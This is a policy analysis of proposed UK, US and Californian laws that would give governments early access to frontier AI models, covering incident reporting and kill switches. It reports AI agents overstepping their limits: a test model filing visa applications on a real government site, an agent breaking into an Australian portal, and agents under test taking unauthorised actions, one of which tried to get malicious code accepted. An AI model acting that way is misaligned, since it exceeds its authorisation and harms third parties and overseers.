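On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Act and a statutory body that could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that developers keep updating their systems, so there is never a final version to test. The body would have a permanent queue if it had to test every update, but if it tested each system only once, a developer could add a dangerous ability afterwards.

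In the same month, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines by its capacity to override the authorities and seriously damage British security. Under the bill, the government would also monitor and restrict the "precursors" that developers need to build such a system. That might give officials very early notice, but the bill had no government backing and was unlikely to get far, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

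On 12 October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and to prevent them, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. The opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and punish companies that refuse.

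Even if Smith is right, the powers may apply too late to give advance warning. In her example, the bill covers a developer because an energy company or data centre uses its model, which would normally happen after release. It isn't clear whether Parliament has passed the clause.

The most detailed proposal came on 18 November from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers over model access, incident reporting and release.

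A House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This separation would let AISI keep working with developers as a technical partner while the regulator issued orders. In its report's summary, the committee calls for safety evidence before release but doesn't specify how many days before.

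The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international "Manchester Compact". Under its four principles, developers would tell governments about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

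Burnham hopes to agree the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. In the meantime, he has asked companies to be transparent. In December 2026, two and a half years after the manifesto, Britain still had no AI act requiring developers to share unreleased models.

### Bills in Congress and proposals in California

The American AI Security Act would guarantee the most time, with a 30-day evaluation by the National Security Agency before release. If the agency took two weeks to test a model and tell a cabinet secretary, the secretary would have at least 16 days' notice. But the bill would guarantee that notice only if it also set a deadline for telling someone.

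The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, would instead require large developers to produce model cards, incident reports and plans for managing severe risks, and to submit to audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Licensed private organisations would do the checking, and the government could revoke their licences. As its sponsors describe it, the bill does not give government testers a fixed period to test an unreleased model.

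Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this system of private checks, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to the office of one of the sponsors, federal rules would replace the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. If so, California officials might lose their quarterly summaries. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December.

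Other proposals deal with parts of the problem:

- The Great American AI Act, a draft published in June, would have put CAISI on a statutory footing and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present allocation. Its guidelines would have stayed voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The money could shorten tests without giving testers the model any earlier.
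- The AI Kill Switch Act would make certain developers keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*. It would help officials respond to a late warning.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
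- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

The November elections improved the prospects for such bills, but President Trump can veto them. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin, who favours legislation, thinks a bill on incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that many, but a stronger one probably would not.

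California may move sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts on 18 November, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Companies would have to undergo independent tests throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The panel also wants to cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and to let officials order an emergency shutdown. The state might assign auditors to companies itself, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Tests during training could give California months of notice if the auditors reported to the state as they worked.

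### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control: safeguards and monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. The auditors report to the board. The Accord gives the government no right to the audit results and suggests only that making these steps law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring.

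On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or 12 February if counted from the first formal meeting on 15 October, as Stan (2026) does in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

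The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website between May and August. In response, the Force announced that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. But reports of this demand mentioned no enforcement method or penalty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, is designing the reporting system, and that Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reports.

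Scott Kupor, Clayton's deputy on the Force, wants officials to be able to verify companies' safety claims instead of relying on self-reporting, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

In November the Force instead urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, as an incentive to report them, according to Shorouk News.

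Mandatory incident reports would give the government early warning only about models that visibly misbehave. Officials might learn months before a model's release that it had attacked a stranger's website during training, but there would be no incident to report if the same model could break into a hospital's network and never tried.

The table shows the least notice that each law or proposal would guarantee before a public release.

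| Law or proposal | Position in late 2026 | What it would give a government | Guaranteed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code's model reports | In use by signatories | Risk assessment and test results | None; full report up to 15 business days after European launch |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Transparency report; quarterly summaries on internal use | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as California | None |
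| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Safety audits | Not established |
| Chinese registration | In force | Security assessment, mainly of content | No fixed minimum; clearance before launch in practice |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November | The model itself | 30 days of access; no known deadline for telling a minister |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Model cards, audits and incident reports | None known |
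| California panel's proposals | Recommendations | Independent tests from training onwards | Not specified |
| British committees' proposals | Recommendations | Tests or safety evidence before release | Not specified |
| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | Nothing required | None |

### The case for a duty

Supporters of a legal duty argue that voluntary access fails when governments most need a warning. A developer has little reason to withhold a harmless model, but may withhold a dangerous one because it is in a hurry to release it, fears a bad test result or is under pressure from another government.

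The best evidence for a legal duty is that AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models for cybersecurity. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving it to AISI, but this is weaker evidence because Google's later tests found no dangerous level of ability. AISI has had early access to most other major models, so voluntary access has usually worked, but not reliably.

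A British law might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered the model only to organisations in the United States, and could have argued that it had released nothing in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then choose not to launch the model there. An American law would have more force, because most of these companies can't leave their home market.

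Supporters have better evidence on incident reports. OpenAI learned in August about its agent's break-in at an Australian government portal but didn't tell the government until mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. A deadline of 48 hours from discovery would have required notice at least two weeks earlier. Australia has since agreed to consider mandatory notice and independent assessments of models, and to set up a regulator. But the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold, so a badly drafted duty can fail to cover a serious incident.

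### The case against

Opponents say compulsory tests would delay useful models, including those used to defend networks. Smith cites GovAI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures don't show that testing laws caused the delays, because Britain has no such law and still had more than half as many affected releases as the EU.

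Apollo Research received the first Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint 12 days before the model's launch. If Anthropic had no earlier version fit to share, a law requiring a 30-day test would have delayed the launch by roughly 18 days. The delay would be shorter for a company that planned for the test from the start, and the total delay would be longer if every update needed a test.

Political misuse is a more serious objection. An official who can delay a release could use that power to punish a critic, favour a company that supports the government or keep a model from a foreign rival. The American government has already used access to models in a dispute with an ally, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. It did so without a testing law, and the companies had no published criteria to appeal to. A statute could limit what officials may ask for and let a court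 review their decisions. But a vague one would give officials more power than they have now, and Smith complains that Parliament had almost no time to scrutinise the clause in the British bill.

Compulsory tests would also give more people access to unreleased models, raising the risk of leaks, though there is no known case of AISI or CAISI leaking one. AISI's tests have caused another kind of security problem. According to eWeek, agents under test in July carried out 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One of the agents tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm. A law requiring more such tests would also need rules for containing them.

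Opponents also expect companies to say less once lawyers have to approve every answer. Clayton wants the dialogue between companies and government to be "candid and comprehensive", and the Force proposed its liability limits because officials thought the threat of penalties might deter companies from sharing information. These officials deal with the companies, but they published no measurements to support their judgement. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks in the same week that the state's panel called for fuller incident reports, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to report as little as it can.

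But voluntary relations can also make testers less candid. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A duty to provide access would ease that pressure, since a company couldn't respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. Legislators could combine this duty with the Force's idea of limiting liability, so that a company would have to provide the model but its engineers could explain the weaknesses without giving evidence to people who might sue.
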